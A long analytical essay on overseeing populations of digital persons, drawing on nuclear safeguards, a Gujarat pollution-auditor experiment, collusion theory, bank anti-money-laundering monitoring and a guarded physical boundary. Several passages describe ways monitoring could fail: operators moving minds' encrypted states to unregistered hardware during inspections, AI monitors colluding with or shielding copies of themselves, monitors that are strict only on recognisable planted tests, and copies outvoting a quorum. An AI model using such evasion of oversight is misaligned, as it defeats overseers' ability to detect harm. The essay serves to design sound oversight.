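The IAEA counts a refusal of access as a possible anomaly, meaning something that might result from diversion or that prevents the agency from ruling diversion out. An overseer could treat a data centre operator's refusal to admit inspectors the same way. But it could not treat encryption as suspicious, because that would cast suspicion on every innocent resident of an encrypted home.

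### Unregistered hardware

For digital persons, the equivalent of Iraq's secret programme is a computer that the overseer does not know about. The minds on it could plan crimes, or its owner could mistreat them, without anything appearing on a monitored channel.

Suppose half of all harmful acts begin on unregistered hardware, where the overseer detects none of them. If it detects 90% of the rest, it detects 45% overall. Better reviewers who caught 99% of the harmful acts on registered hardware would raise this to only 49.5%. Finding and registering half of the hidden hardware, with the original reviewers, would raise it to 67.5% if half of the hidden harmful acts began there. In practice, people who intended harm would probably move to whatever hardware was still hidden, so the gain would be smaller.

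The overseer could try to account for chips as the IAEA accounts for plutonium. It would add new chips to the stock, subtract those that owners had scrapped, and check that the rest were in their recorded locations. Chips are easier to count than plutonium powder, but in a stock of ten million, records that were 99.9% accurate could still leave 10,000 chips unaccounted for. If each chip could run one digital person, the missing chips could run 10,000 unregistered persons.

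Nobody knows how much hardware a digital person would need. If it took a warehouse of specialised chips, the overseer could look for large purchases and unusual electricity use. If an ordinary home computer were enough, the register would have to cover private homes, and even a very thorough one would probably miss many machines.

Inspectors would also have to stop operators from moving minds during an inspection. The IAEA sometimes inspects several plants at once, because a plant could otherwise cover a shortage by borrowing material from another, and inspectors would count it twice. A dishonest data centre operator would instead want to hide a surplus of minds. Moving plutonium takes vehicles and guards, but the operator could pause the extra minds, send their encrypted states over a network to an unregistered site, and show the inspectors a half-empty building. To prevent this, inspectors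 would have to start monitoring the network connections before the operator learned of the inspection.

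## Pollution auditors in Gujarat: when monitor and monitored collude

A larger inspection budget helps only if the inspectors report what they find. In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting factories must have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year and send the results to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The scheme began in 1996. For almost two decades, each plant normally chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported too much pollution could expect to lose the customer.

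*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports on a two-year experiment that changed the audit system for about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. Most of the plants made textiles.

### Readings just below the limit

The old system had safeguards on paper. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could strike off auditors who filed false reports. The board also had real power over the plants, and in the year before the experiment it cut off utilities to about one in ten.

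Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. So many auditors were presumably skipping some of the measurements.

The researchers sent staff from engineering colleges, without warning, to measure the same pollutants at the same places and learn the true emissions. The auditors had reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for dust in boiler smoke, but these repeat measurements, or back-checks, showed that 59% were above it. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

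The auditors mostly chose numbers slightly below the limit, which were less likely to attract attention than very low ones. They also missed that some plants were much cleaner than the law required, probably because writing down a safe number was cheaper than taking a measurement.

### A different way to hire auditors

The researchers randomly placed 233 plants under a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

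1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover an honest audit and a small profit.
3. Engineering college staff back-checked a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the staff would check.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

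False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, from 29% of readings to around 5%. The auditors did not become perfectly honest, as the readings for dust show:

| System | Auditors' readings at 75–100% of the limit | Back-checks at 75–100% of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses and pays the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants they audited under the new system. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

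The experiment cannot separate the effects of the four parts. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but every auditor in the new system got the bonus scheme at once, so there was no random comparison. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing numbers if there were no back-checks, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in customers if auditors were not assigned at random.

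The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes as a 28% cut in emissions. Nearly all of the drop was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the effect, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the highest readings. They think those readings are genuine, because the same plants had polluted heavily before.

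The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. This fits how the board punished violations. It threatened closure or ordered a disconnection in over 70% of its actions against plants at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of those against plants just above it. Honest monitoring reduced pollution mainly where a true report would have led to a severe penalty.

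In 2015, Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state, using software that gives neither auditors nor officials any say in who audits whom. According to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study, the revised scheme also included a set fee and rechecks by academic auditors.

The Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since put random assignment into national rules for environmental audits. The rules also mention audits assigned by a project's own developer, and they leave fees to later guidelines, so a national scheme could adopt random assignment without the separate pay. In March 2026 the ministry appointed an agency to run the scheme, but the agency still had to certify its auditors (National Productivity Council's *About Environment Audit Designated Agency*).

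### Why a supervisor covers for the person below

Duflo and her colleagues ran an experiment on a problem that economists had already studied in theory. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) considers a principal who wants work done, an agent who does it, and a supervisor who sees more of the work than the principal can. In Gujarat, the principal is the board, the agent is the plant and the supervisor is the auditor; for digital persons, they would be the overseer, the person and the monitor.

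In Tirole's example, a worker makes parts, and an engineer inspects a sample and reports how many are faulty. If the two cannot make secret deals, the employer can get honest reports cheaply by paying the engineer a fixed wage, so that he gains nothing by lying. The employer then bases the worker's pay on the engineer's report.

Secret deals ruin this arrangement. The worker can offer the engineer a share of the pay he would lose if the engineer reported honestly, and an engineer on a fixed wage loses nothing by accepting. Tirole finds that in the extreme case, where the employer has no other information about quality, it cannot get any useful information from the engineer however much it pays, so it gains nothing by hiring him.

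Tirole cites studies of French state organisations by the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen usually sided with their workers and revealed little about their own workshops. The side payment a foreman receives is seldom cash, but may be an easier life or a later favour.

A reviewer who cares only about the payoff will report honestly when the reward for reporting is worth more to them than the largest bribe the agent can offer. Agents will offer at most what they would lose from an honest report. If a digital thief faces a $50,000 fine, a reviewer who catches the thief could demand up to $50,000 to stay silent, so the overseer must offer the reviewer more than that to report the theft. If the thief can offer only favours, and a favour that costs the thief $50,000 is worth $25,000 to the reviewer, a reward just above $25,000 is enough.

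A reward larger than the thief's loss gives the reviewer and the thief another reason to collude. If a report earns the reviewer $60,000 and costs the thief $50,000, the two can stage a theft, report it and share the $10,000 profit.

Tirole expects long relationships to make collusion easier, since each side can trust the other to return a favour. Organisations may therefore prefer to hire outside consultants, move officials between posts and make supervisors follow rules that leave them little discretion. This may help explain why modest incentives worked in Gujarat. The gap in pay between the most and least accurate auditors was only 17,500 rupees (about $350) per audit, and a plant afraid of losing its electricity could presumably have offered more. But the auditor was a stranger who might report the offer and would probably not be back the next year.

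### Larger penalties, larger bribes

If an overseer uses severe penalties to make up for having few checks, collusion can become more expensive to prevent. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) shows that a harsher punishment for a dishonest manager raises the bribe that the manager may offer the auditor. In the paper's model, the harshest possible deterrent is not the best one, even if auditing is free and punishments are unlimited.

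A fine of $212,000 might deter a thief who has a 4.5% chance of detection and stands to gain $10,000. But it also gives a thief who is caught a reason to offer the reviewer a bribe of up to $212,000. If reviewers accept, the chance of punishment falls below 4.5% and the fine no longer deters theft.

Kofman and Lawarree also consider internal auditors, who cost nothing extra but may collude, and external auditors, who are expensive but never collude. An overseer can use both by having the internal auditor review everything and occasionally sending the external one to repeat the work.

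Suppose an internal auditor earns $3,000 for reporting a violation. The external auditor repeats 20% of the reviews, and an internal auditor caught hiding a violation loses a career worth $20,000. Hiding a violation then costs the internal auditor an average of $7,000, which is the $3,000 reward plus 20% of $20,000. A bribe of $8,000 would cover that, but $6,000 would not. To rule out the larger bribe, the overseer could raise the reward above $4,000 or have the external auditor repeat more than 25% of the reviews.

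An external auditor can recheck a monitor's work only if the evidence is still available. In Gujarat, a boiler usually emitted similar smoke ten days later, so an auditor could measure it again. A digital person's message is easier to recheck than smoke because it stays the same as long as somebody keeps a copy. But if only the monitor keeps a copy, it can destroy the evidence against itself.

The model assumes that the external auditor is honest, but in practice that honesty may not last. Duflo and her colleagues warn that their results might weaken over a longer period if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

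Preventing all collusion may also cost too much. *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1996) models a principal who cannot tell honest auditors from dishonest ones. To make the dishonest auditors refuse bribes, the principal has to reward the honest ones as well. Suppose auditors find 20 violations, one of which a dishonest auditor would hide if not rewarded. At $10,000 per report, the principal would spend $200,000 to reveal that one violation. This might be worth paying to uncover a planned poisoning, but probably not a small fraud.

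A supervisor can also collude by taking a payment to stop monitoring. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes this from lying about what the supervisor found. Gujarat's cheap audits probably involved both. If a monitor has stopped looking, an overseer who searches its records will find no hidden evidence, because the monitor never collected any.

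### Monitors that need no bribe

A digital monitor might protect the mind it reviews even if no one paid it to. If the two are copies of one mind, the monitor may care about the other's fate as much as its own. It may also find the other's reasons persuasive because it would have reasoned the same way. Minds that only share an origin, such as two AI systems built from the same earlier model, could have these sympathies to a lesser degree.

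A monitor's sympathy for the sender has the same effect as a bribe. If an honest report would cost the sender $50,000, and the monitor minds that loss as much as its own, the overseer would have to offer the monitor more than $50,000 for the report. An overseer who looked for suspicious payments would find none, because the sender has promised nothing.

The monitor may also have no sympathy but fail to notice the harm. If a mind does not realise that a contract is exploitative, it may write it, and its copy may approve it, both in good faith. METR's AI reviewers often accepted the point of view of the agents they were investigating. This could have been due to sympathy, a shared blind spot or ordinary carelessness, and their verdicts alone are not enough to tell which.

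Encryption would make it harder to rule out a deliberate bargain, because the overseer could not read messages between the monitor and the sender.

### What a second monitor adds

Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of harmful outputs, and the overseer investigates everything that either of them flags. A harmful output gets through only if both miss it. Let *m* be the share that each monitor misses, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if they are identical. Then:

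share that both miss = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

If each monitor misses 10% of harmful outputs (*m* = 10%), two independent monitors both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of them. A correlation of 0.5 between their misses adds 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 4.5 percentage points, for a total of 5.5%. The table applies these rates to the overseer of one million digital persons, who together produce ten harmful outputs a day, or 3,650 a year.

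| Correlation between misses | Share that both miss | Harmful outputs that get through in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 37 |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 69 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 201 |
| 0.9 | 9.1% | 332 |
| 1 | 10% | 365 |

A single monitor would let 365 through. An independent second monitor would catch about 328 of these, and one with a correlation of 0.5 with the first would catch half as many. An identical one would catch none but cost as much to run.

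Adding more copies of a monitor does not solve the problem. Suppose no copy can recognise 5% of harmful outputs, and each copy misses another 5% by chance. Two copies together miss about 5.3%, and a hundred copies still miss 5%. Unanimous approval from all hundred would look like strong evidence that an output was safe, but they would also unanimously approve every harmful output in that 5%.

A weaker monitor can be a better addition than a stronger one if its mistakes differ from the first monitor's. If the first monitor misses 10% of harmful outputs, adding one that misses 30% independently reduces the share that both miss to 3%. Adding one that misses only 10%, but whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first monitor's, leaves 5.5%. However, the weaker monitor may raise more false alarms, and independent monitors have fewer false alarms in common, so the overseer's reviewers would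 have more outputs to check.

### Choosing monitors with different origins

An overseer can reduce correlated misses by using monitors from different origins. This helps whatever the monitors want, since incentives cannot make a monitor notice something it is unable to recognise. It also weakens a monitor's sympathy for the mind it checks, because it has less reason to identify with a mind unlike its own.

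AI monitors from rival companies may still be alike, because they may have learned from much of the same text. Emulations of different people might make more varied monitors, but not if the technology begins with a few scanned brains that everyone copies.

The overseer can measure part of the correlation between the monitors' misses by planting harmful outputs among the real ones and comparing the monitors' verdicts. If it planted 1,000 and each monitor missed 100, about ten shared misses would suggest independence, while 55 would suggest a correlation of 0.5. The test covers only the kinds of harm that the overseer thought to plant, so two monitors could look independent and still both miss a kind that the overseer overlooked.

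### Back-checks with known answers

The back-checkers in Gujarat took a second measurement and compared it with the auditor's, without knowing the right answer in advance. This worked well because violations were common. More than 40% of the true readings at plants under the old system were above the limit, so a random sample soon exposed a dishonest auditor.

Random rechecks would reveal very little about a monitor that looks for a harm occurring once in ten million outputs. If the monitor missed three harmful outputs a day, the overseer's 1,000 reviewers would find one about every ten weeks, even if they did nothing but rechecks.

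Planted cases solve this problem because the overseer can make as many as it needs. Duflo and her colleagues mention a similar theoretical proposal, in which the principal secretly changes something at random and sees whether the supervisor reports it. Planted cases would also expose a monitor that had stopped checking.

The overseer can also test whether the monitor is more lenient toward its own copies, by planting 1,000 harmful outputs that appear to come from those copies and 1,000 similar ones that appear to come from strangers. If the monitor missed 150 of the first group and 100 of the second, the difference would probably not be due to chance. This resembles the comparison in Gujarat between the same audit firm's reports under two systems.

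One advantage of random rechecks over planted cases is that the monitor can't recognise them, because the overseer selects the output only after the monitor has given its verdict. A planted case may look artificial, and a monitor that can tell the difference could be strict in tests and lenient otherwise. An overseer might make planted cases more realistic by basing them on real harmful outputs from the past, but when harm is rare there are few to copy.

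Back-checks depend only partly on monitors caring about rewards. The threat of losing pay or work deters only a monitor that wants to keep them, but the overseer can replace any monitor that fails a back-check, whether or not it minds. A copy of the failed monitor will probably fail too, however.

### Random assignment and separate pay

Random assignment stops senders from choosing a lenient monitor. If one monitor in ten sympathises with a certain sender, that sender will pick it every time if allowed to choose, but will get it only one time in ten under random assignment. This works even if the monitors don't care about money, but not if they are all copies of the same mind. The overseer should therefore exclude a sender's copies and close relatives before drawing a monitor, which requires a reliable record of where each mind came from.

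Random assignment in Gujarat also worked by changing the auditors' incentives, because leniency no longer brought them repeat business. It would not have this second effect on a monitor that did not care about future work.

Separate pay works only if the monitor cares about rewards. It may work for a digital person who reviews outputs for a living and needs money for computing time. A simple program with no wants cannot take a bribe, and higher pay would not affect it. Separate pay would also have little effect on a mind designed to put a shared cause above its own interests.

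If data centre operators choose and pay for the monitoring programs that review their own residents, a supplier whose program raises too many alarms may lose customers to a more lenient rival. The supplier then has the same incentive as the Gujarat auditors, even though the program itself has no interest in the outcome. A central pool could pay suppliers instead, but the overseer would also have to control updates and settings, because an operator who can raise the alarm threshold can reduce the number of alarms without bribing anyone.

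## Bank transaction monitoring: reviewing a whole population's actions

Gujarat's auditors visited each factory once a year, but banks monitor their customers' transactions every day to catch money laundering, the practice of making criminal earnings look legitimate. The monitoring covers almost everyone with an account, though banks cannot know what any customer intends. It is probably the closest existing system to one that would review every digital person's actions.

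In the United States, the system rests on the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) administers. It works roughly like this:

1. The bank checks who the customer is. If the customer is a company, the bank usually also has to find out who owns it.
2. Software compares the customer's transactions with fixed rules or a statistical model. It raises an alert if something looks unusual, such as a run of cash deposits just under $10,000.
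3. An employee looks at the alert and either closes it or opens a case.
4. If the case still looks suspicious, the bank sends FinCEN a suspicious activity report. Banks must do this for transactions of $5,000 or more if they have reason to suspect a crime, or if they know of no reasonable explanation for behaviour that is unusual for that customer.
5. The report enters a database that 464 government agencies can search. An investigator may act on it within days, come across it years later or never open it.

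Banks also report anyone who handles more than $10,000 in cash in a day, even if the activity looks innocent. Some people split their deposits to stay under that limit. Banks, casinos, money transfer firms and other institutions cited suspicions of this in a total of 1.25 million reports in the 2025 fiscal year.

Much of this system only observes. A bank may file a report without taking any action on the account, as Subject to Inquiry's *Talk to Your Customers* (2026) notes, and the payment may already have gone through.

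### How many alerts are false

In the 2025 fiscal year, US institutions filed 21.5 million cash reports and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, the latter up from 4.3 million in 2022. FinCEN receives the reports directly, so these counts are reliable, but they measure how much banks report, not how much crime banks find.

The figures for alerts are weaker evidence because they come from *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey of 19 large US banks by the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for them. In 2017 these banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, so roughly 96% of alerts led to no report. Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. If that share applied to all 19 banks, about one alert in 625 would have led law enforcement to contact the bank.

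The survey is old, and its sponsor wants lighter rules. The 4% figure also understates how much investigators use the reports, because they can read them in the database without contacting the bank.

The 96% figure is the share of alerts that did not lead to a report. A false-alarm rate, in the sense used for AI monitors, would be the share of harmless payments that set off an alert. Some of the closed alerts may have involved real crimes, and some of the reports describe innocent people. The banks also cannot work out their detection rate, because nobody knows how many crimes raised no alert.

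The same banks also check payments and accounts against lists of people under US sanctions. The median rate of true matches was 0.00004%, or one in 2.5 million, and some banks found none among their customers. Software can evidently search for something almost as rare as the harmful output in the example of one million digital persons, which was one in ten million, although a name on a list is much easier to recognise than a harmful intention.

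### What the monitoring costs

The 19 banks employed more than 14,000 people on this work and spent about $2.4 billion, or $150 per alert. That figure somewhat overstates the cost of reviewing an alert, because the money also paid for identity checks and cash reports. At $150 each, the 10,000 false alarms a day from the more selective monitor of digital persons would cost about $550 million a year, or $550 per person, which seems affordable.

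Estimates of the time per report differ by a factor of ten. The securities industry group SIFMA's *Joint Trades to FinCEN* contrasts the banks' figure of 21.41 hours with FinCEN's 1.98. The Bank Policy Institute (2024) calculated the higher figure by dividing the total hours of the staff involved at 15 large banks by the number of reports filed, so the figure includes time spent on alerts that did not lead to a report. FinCEN has counted less of the work. In 2020 it estimated the burden of only the last three of six stages, which begin once a bank has a case to evaluate, according to Sidley's *FinCEN Looks to Financial Industry for Comment on Burden Imposed* (2020).

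If banks still raise about 25 alerts per report, 21.41 hours per report is about 51 minutes per alert. That is slightly more than the 48 minutes the overseer's reviewers could spend on each alarm from the selective monitor.

The cost to the whole economy is less certain. The US Government Accountability Office's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) found that 11 banks, which were not a representative sample, each spent between $14,000 and $21 million on compliance in 2018. This was about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and under 1% at each of the three largest. A commonly cited national figure of $59 billion a year comes from a survey by LexisNexis, which sells compliance services.

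### How much criminal money the authorities recover

Every available estimate of the share is low:

- Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated that between 2010 and 2014 authorities froze 2.2% of criminal proceeds in the EU and finally confiscated 1.1%, according to Statewatch's *Crime pays well, says Europol report* (2016). EU ministers were still discussing a confiscation rate below 2% in January 2026, as Agence Europe's *Faced with a confiscation rate of less than 2%* reports.
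- The UN's drugs and crime office estimated that authorities worldwide seize less than 1% of laundered money, a figure that Europol's *Criminal asset recovery in the EU* cites.
- Ronald Pol, in *Anti-money laundering* (2020), puts the effect on criminal finances below 0.1%. A passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) gives his inputs: authorities intercept about $3 billion of $3 trillion a year, while compliance costs businesses more than $300 billion.

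Authorities know how much they seize but have to estimate how much criminals earn. An EU report covered in Agence Europe's *EU law enforcement agencies still only succeed in recovering a tiny proportion* found no fully reliable data on illicit proceeds, and its estimate for nine criminal markets ranged from €92 billion to €188 billion. This uncertainty doesn't change the conclusion that authorities recover only a small share. Pol's estimate of criminal income would have to be 100 times too high for $3 billion to be even 10% of the actual total.

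It is less clear whether this makes the monitoring a failure, because some of the seizures had nothing to do with bank reports, and some reports helped convict people whose money was never found.

Authorities recover much more when a victim tells them what to look for. FinCEN runs a programme that helps victims of online fraud trace stolen money abroad. In the 2025 fiscal year, victims reported $362.6 million to the programme, and its partners froze half of that. These are selected cases, because the victims knew about the theft and could often say where the money had gone. Still, the contrast suggests that an overseer should make it easy for digital persons to complain, and not rely on monitors to find everything.

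### Evidence for later, and deterrence

Defenders of the system reply that seizing money was never its main purpose. Bank reports give investigators evidence they can use later, and the risk of being reported discourages some criminals from using banks.

The evidence that Bank Secrecy Act reports help later investigations is fairly strong. In a representative survey of staff at six federal agencies, more than 72% said they had used the reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. According to GAO, staff most often found them useful for identifying new suspects or expanding existing cases. The criminal investigation arm of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, opened 88.6% of its 2025 cases on people with at least one such report linked to them.

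That last figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two-thirds of the IRS cases involved someone linked to a cash report, and banks file those on anyone who handles enough cash. People who run cash businesses would have these reports on file whether or not they evaded tax. Measuring how much the reports helped would require comparing these suspects with similar people whom the IRS did not investigate.

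Only 11.7% of the IRS cases began with a suspicious activity report. *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (Anthony, 2026), by a critic at the libertarian Cato Institute, uses this share to estimate that these reports started about 275 IRS investigations in the year. Anthony had to guess the total number of cases, about 2,600, by averaging earlier years, and the estimate excludes investigations by the FBI and every other agency. But even if the reports started ten times as many investigations, fewer than one report in 1,000 would have started one.

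Anthony argues that if most reports help only after the police have noticed a crime, the police could get a warrant for the records instead. The police may not know which bank to ask, but US law partly solves this problem. In cases of suspected terrorism or money laundering, investigators can ask nearly 14,000 institutions at once whether a named suspect has an account there. They made 1,065 such requests in the 2025 fiscal year and got 64,259 positive responses.

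An overseer of digital persons could similarly have operators store everyone's readable outputs under seal, and open a person's record only when it had grounds to suspect them. Most people would then never have a stranger read their letters. But sealed storage cannot stop a harmful act, so it suits fraud better than an order for a pathogen.

Deterrence is much harder to measure. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, call the system complicated, expensive and seemingly far from effective, though they accept that its efficacy is hard to measure. El Khoury (2026), in *Dirty Money and Policy Gaps*, a book review for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, finds that decades of effort have not meaningfully curtailed laundering. Long-standing estimates put illicit finance at 2% to 5% of the world's economic output, a range so wide that monitoring could have cut laundering by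 half, from 4% to 2%, without anyone being able to show it. Researchers also have no similar modern economy without these laws to use as a comparison.

It is possible to measure how often bank monitoring reports support investigations. A 2025 review in *Crime and Justice* concludes that they frequently do in the US, according to Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025). To learn more, an overseer could randomly vary the rate of review among groups of digital persons and compare the harm discovered later.

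### Why banks report too much

A bank earns money from its customers, as Gujarat's auditors did from the plants, so it has a reason to overlook its customers' crimes. Regulators counter this with penalties. FinCEN alone imposed more than $1.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. In August 2026 it fined a unit of the Swiss bank UBS $125 million, a record for a broker-dealer, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

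But a needless report rarely gets a bank into trouble, so banks tend to file when in doubt, a practice known as defensive reporting. Adams & Reese's *SAR Quality Over Quantity*, by a lawyer who advises banks, says that many reports describe unusual but lawful conduct and often lack the context an investigator would need.

The rule for when to flag an output also explains this behaviour, because a false alarm costs the bank much less, relative to a miss, than it costs the public. Suppose a report takes about $1,000 of staff time, and a missed crime costs the bank $1 million in expected penalties. For the public, a needless report also wastes an investigator's time and may harm the customer, while a missed crime does $50,000 of damage:

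| Whose costs | Needless report | Missed report | Report when the odds of a crime exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's | $1,000 | $1 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| The public's | $5,000 | $50,000 | 1 in 10 |

With these made-up numbers, the bank reports people on evidence 100 times weaker than the public would want. Lowering the expected penalty to $50,000 would move the bank's threshold to 1 in 50. That is still too low, because the bank does not bear the harm to its customer. An overseer could avoid the same problem with data centre operators by charging them for false alarms as well as misses, although too high a charge for false alarms would make them overlook real harms.

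Banks also get little feedback on which reports are useful. Law enforcement agencies usually do not track whether a report helped them, according to GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022), so FinCEN cannot tell the banks. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that agencies used FinCEN's portal to open only about 5.4% of the cash reports filed between 2014 and 2023. Banks must file these reports for cash transactions above $10,000, a threshold the government set in 1972 and has never adjusted for inflation. An adjusted threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023 and would have eliminated at least 90% of the reports. A fixed threshold could go out of date much sooner in an economy of digital persons who think and trade 1,000 times faster than humans.

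### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, US regulators tried to make banks less afraid of missing suspicious activity. They clarified that a cash transaction near the $10,000 limit does not by itself require a suspicious activity report, and that a bank does not have to document a decision not to file one (Particle News' *Washington Moves to Pare Back Low-Value BSA Reporting With New SAR FAQs*).

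In April 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed a larger change, which is not yet final. Once a bank has set up a proper monitoring programme, only significant or systemic failures to carry it out should lead to major action. FinCEN accepts that no bank can detect every illicit transaction, and wants banks to move staff from low-risk customers to high-risk ones. The Federal Reserve proposed matching rules in July. If the reform works, it will lower the expected penalty for an isolated miss, which is what drives banks to report defensively.

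Other changes reduce what the authorities know about companies. In August 2026 FinCEN permanently exempted US companies from reporting their owners to the government. In November it proposed no longer requiring banks to verify a business customer's owners again each time the customer opens another account, which happens about 5.5 million times a year (Gayed, 2026, *FinCEN Just Moved to Kill a Form Banks File 5 Million Times a Year*). These steps save a lot of work, but without the owners' identities, a monitor may miss that one person controls ten accounts. Digital persons would make this worse, since one mind could open an account for each of its copies.

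The April proposal also encourages banks to use AI. Regulators would give a bank credit for using it effectively, according to Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance*. But a practitioner quoted in Thomson Reuters' *AI-driven SARs* expects AI agents to increase the number of reports, but not necessarily their quality.

Claims about the accuracy of machine-learning screening need care because a bank seldom learns whether a customer was guilty. If it tests a model against its analysts' past decisions, it measures how well the model imitates the analysts. Suppose a model had halved the 16 million alerts in the 2017 survey without losing any of the 640,000 reports. Analysts would have had 8 million fewer alerts to review, although 92% of the remaining alerts would still not have led to a report. But the test would not show whether the model could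 find crimes that the analysts had missed.

Better software also wouldn't add investigators. The selective monitor of digital persons catches seven real harms a day, or about 2,550 a year, in a population of only one million. That is almost as many cases as Anthony estimates for the whole criminal arm of the IRS.

### Accounts closed without explanation

A bank can close the account of a customer it distrusts, and an innocent customer may then struggle to pay rent or receive wages. Bank staff often say little about why they closed the account. US law forbids them to reveal that a suspicious activity report exists, because disclosure could warn a criminal, discourage banks from reporting or endanger the employee who wrote the report.

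The secrecy covers less than many banks assumed. FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), issued with four other regulators in September, confirms that a bank may discuss the transactions of concern with the customer and say that it is closing the account over suspected fraud, but may not mention the report. The statement does not require banks to give an explanation, and it creates no right of appeal.

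In its April proposal, FinCEN acknowledges that banks may come under inappropriate pressure to close accounts, and that they sometimes refuse whole categories of customer. It hopes that a focus on real risks will reduce this. FinCEN's annual review lists searches, arrests and convictions, but Anthony complains that it leaves out the costs, including those borne by people who have lost their accounts.

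A digital person would need an appeal even more than a bank customer does. A customer dropped by one bank can apply to another, but there may be only one overseer, and its decision could cut a digital person off from all work and company. The person would have to learn which output led to the decision, and someone other than the original reviewer would have to hear the case. Identifying the output would reveal something about how the monitor works. The bank regulators' compromise of disclosing the transactions but not the report seems a reasonable model.

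Appeals also take up reviewers' time. If reviewers were as error-prone as the auditors who looked for sabotage in AI research, they would wrongly confirm about 3,100 of the selective monitor's false alarms each day. If everyone affected appealed and each appeal took two hours, the appeals would occupy 775 reviewers, on top of the 1,000 already checking alarms. If reviewers wrongly confirmed only 100 false alarms a day, appeals would occupy 25. But successful appeals would show the overseer which harmless outputs its monitor mistakes for harmful ones.

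Encryption makes an appeal harder to win. A bank customer can explain a strange payment with an invoice, but a digital person's best evidence may be a private conversation or a memory inside an encrypted home. They could release it, but if most innocent people did so, reviewers might start to treat a refusal as a sign of guilt, and people would have to give up their privacy to get their accounts back.

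## A guarded boundary between digital persons and the physical world

In *Why Civilization Goes Virtual* (2026), Ivan Anokhin imagines a society that lives mostly as software in data centres. He proposes letting people talk, argue and run simulations unmonitored, with strict checks only when they want to do something in the physical world. Banks, by contrast, monitor nearly every payment because any of them might be part of a crime.

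The physical boundary is the set of interfaces, such as robots, laboratories and factory machines, through which software can move, make or damage things. Anokhin compares using one to renting a body when you need it. A guard at the boundary could work even if every digital person lived in an encrypted home, because a robot cannot carry out a command it cannot read.

### The argument for watching everyone

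Anokhin wants to avoid the conclusion of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world" argument. In Anokhin's summary, civilisation keeps drawing new technologies out of a box, like balls of different colours, and may one day draw a black ball, a technology that makes it easy to wipe civilisation out.

Suppose anyone could destroy the planet by putting sand in a microwave oven. Sooner or later somebody would do it, through malice, error or negligence. If each of *n* people has a probability *p* of trying in any one year, the probability that at least one of them tries within *t* years is:

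1 − (1 − p)^(n × t)

With eight billion people and a *p* of one in a trillion, this is 0.8% over one year and 55% over a century. Stopping 90% of attempts would lower the century figure to about 8%. Keeping it to 1% would require stopping almost 99% of them.

If so many people can destroy everything, only monitoring all of them seems able to prevent it. In the extreme case, everyone would have to carry a device that let someone watch them at all times. Anokhin doubts that even this would be enough. Some acts might be too quick to intercept, and others too ambiguous or new to recognise without an intolerable number of false alarms.

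### From a request to a physical act

Suppose a digital person wants a robot to replace a pump in a data centre. Under Anokhin's proposal, the request would go through several safeguards:

1. The system logs the request and checks it against a limit on how often the person may act physically.
2. Several layers of reviewers have to approve it.
3. Where possible, the robot follows a fixed script instead of letting the person improvise.
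4. A quorum of minds supervises the robot, so no single one controls it, and they can pause or abort the job.

The script probably helps most because reviewers can examine every movement of a pump replacement in advance, much as engineers could verify the F-16's single recovery manoeuvre. They can then approve the same script thousands of times.

Anokhin does not say how large the quorum should be. Suppose the overseer draws five controllers at random from the population and three must agree before the robot acts. If 1% of the population would approve a destructive act, the probability of drawing at least three such controllers is about one in 100,000. If 10% would, it is about one in 117.

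Someone who could submit the same request 100,000 times would have about a 63% chance of getting a bad quorum at least once, but with a limit of one request a day, this would take 274 years. The calculation assumes that controllers judge independently. Copies of one mind would tend to agree, and a convincing request could persuade several honest controllers at once.

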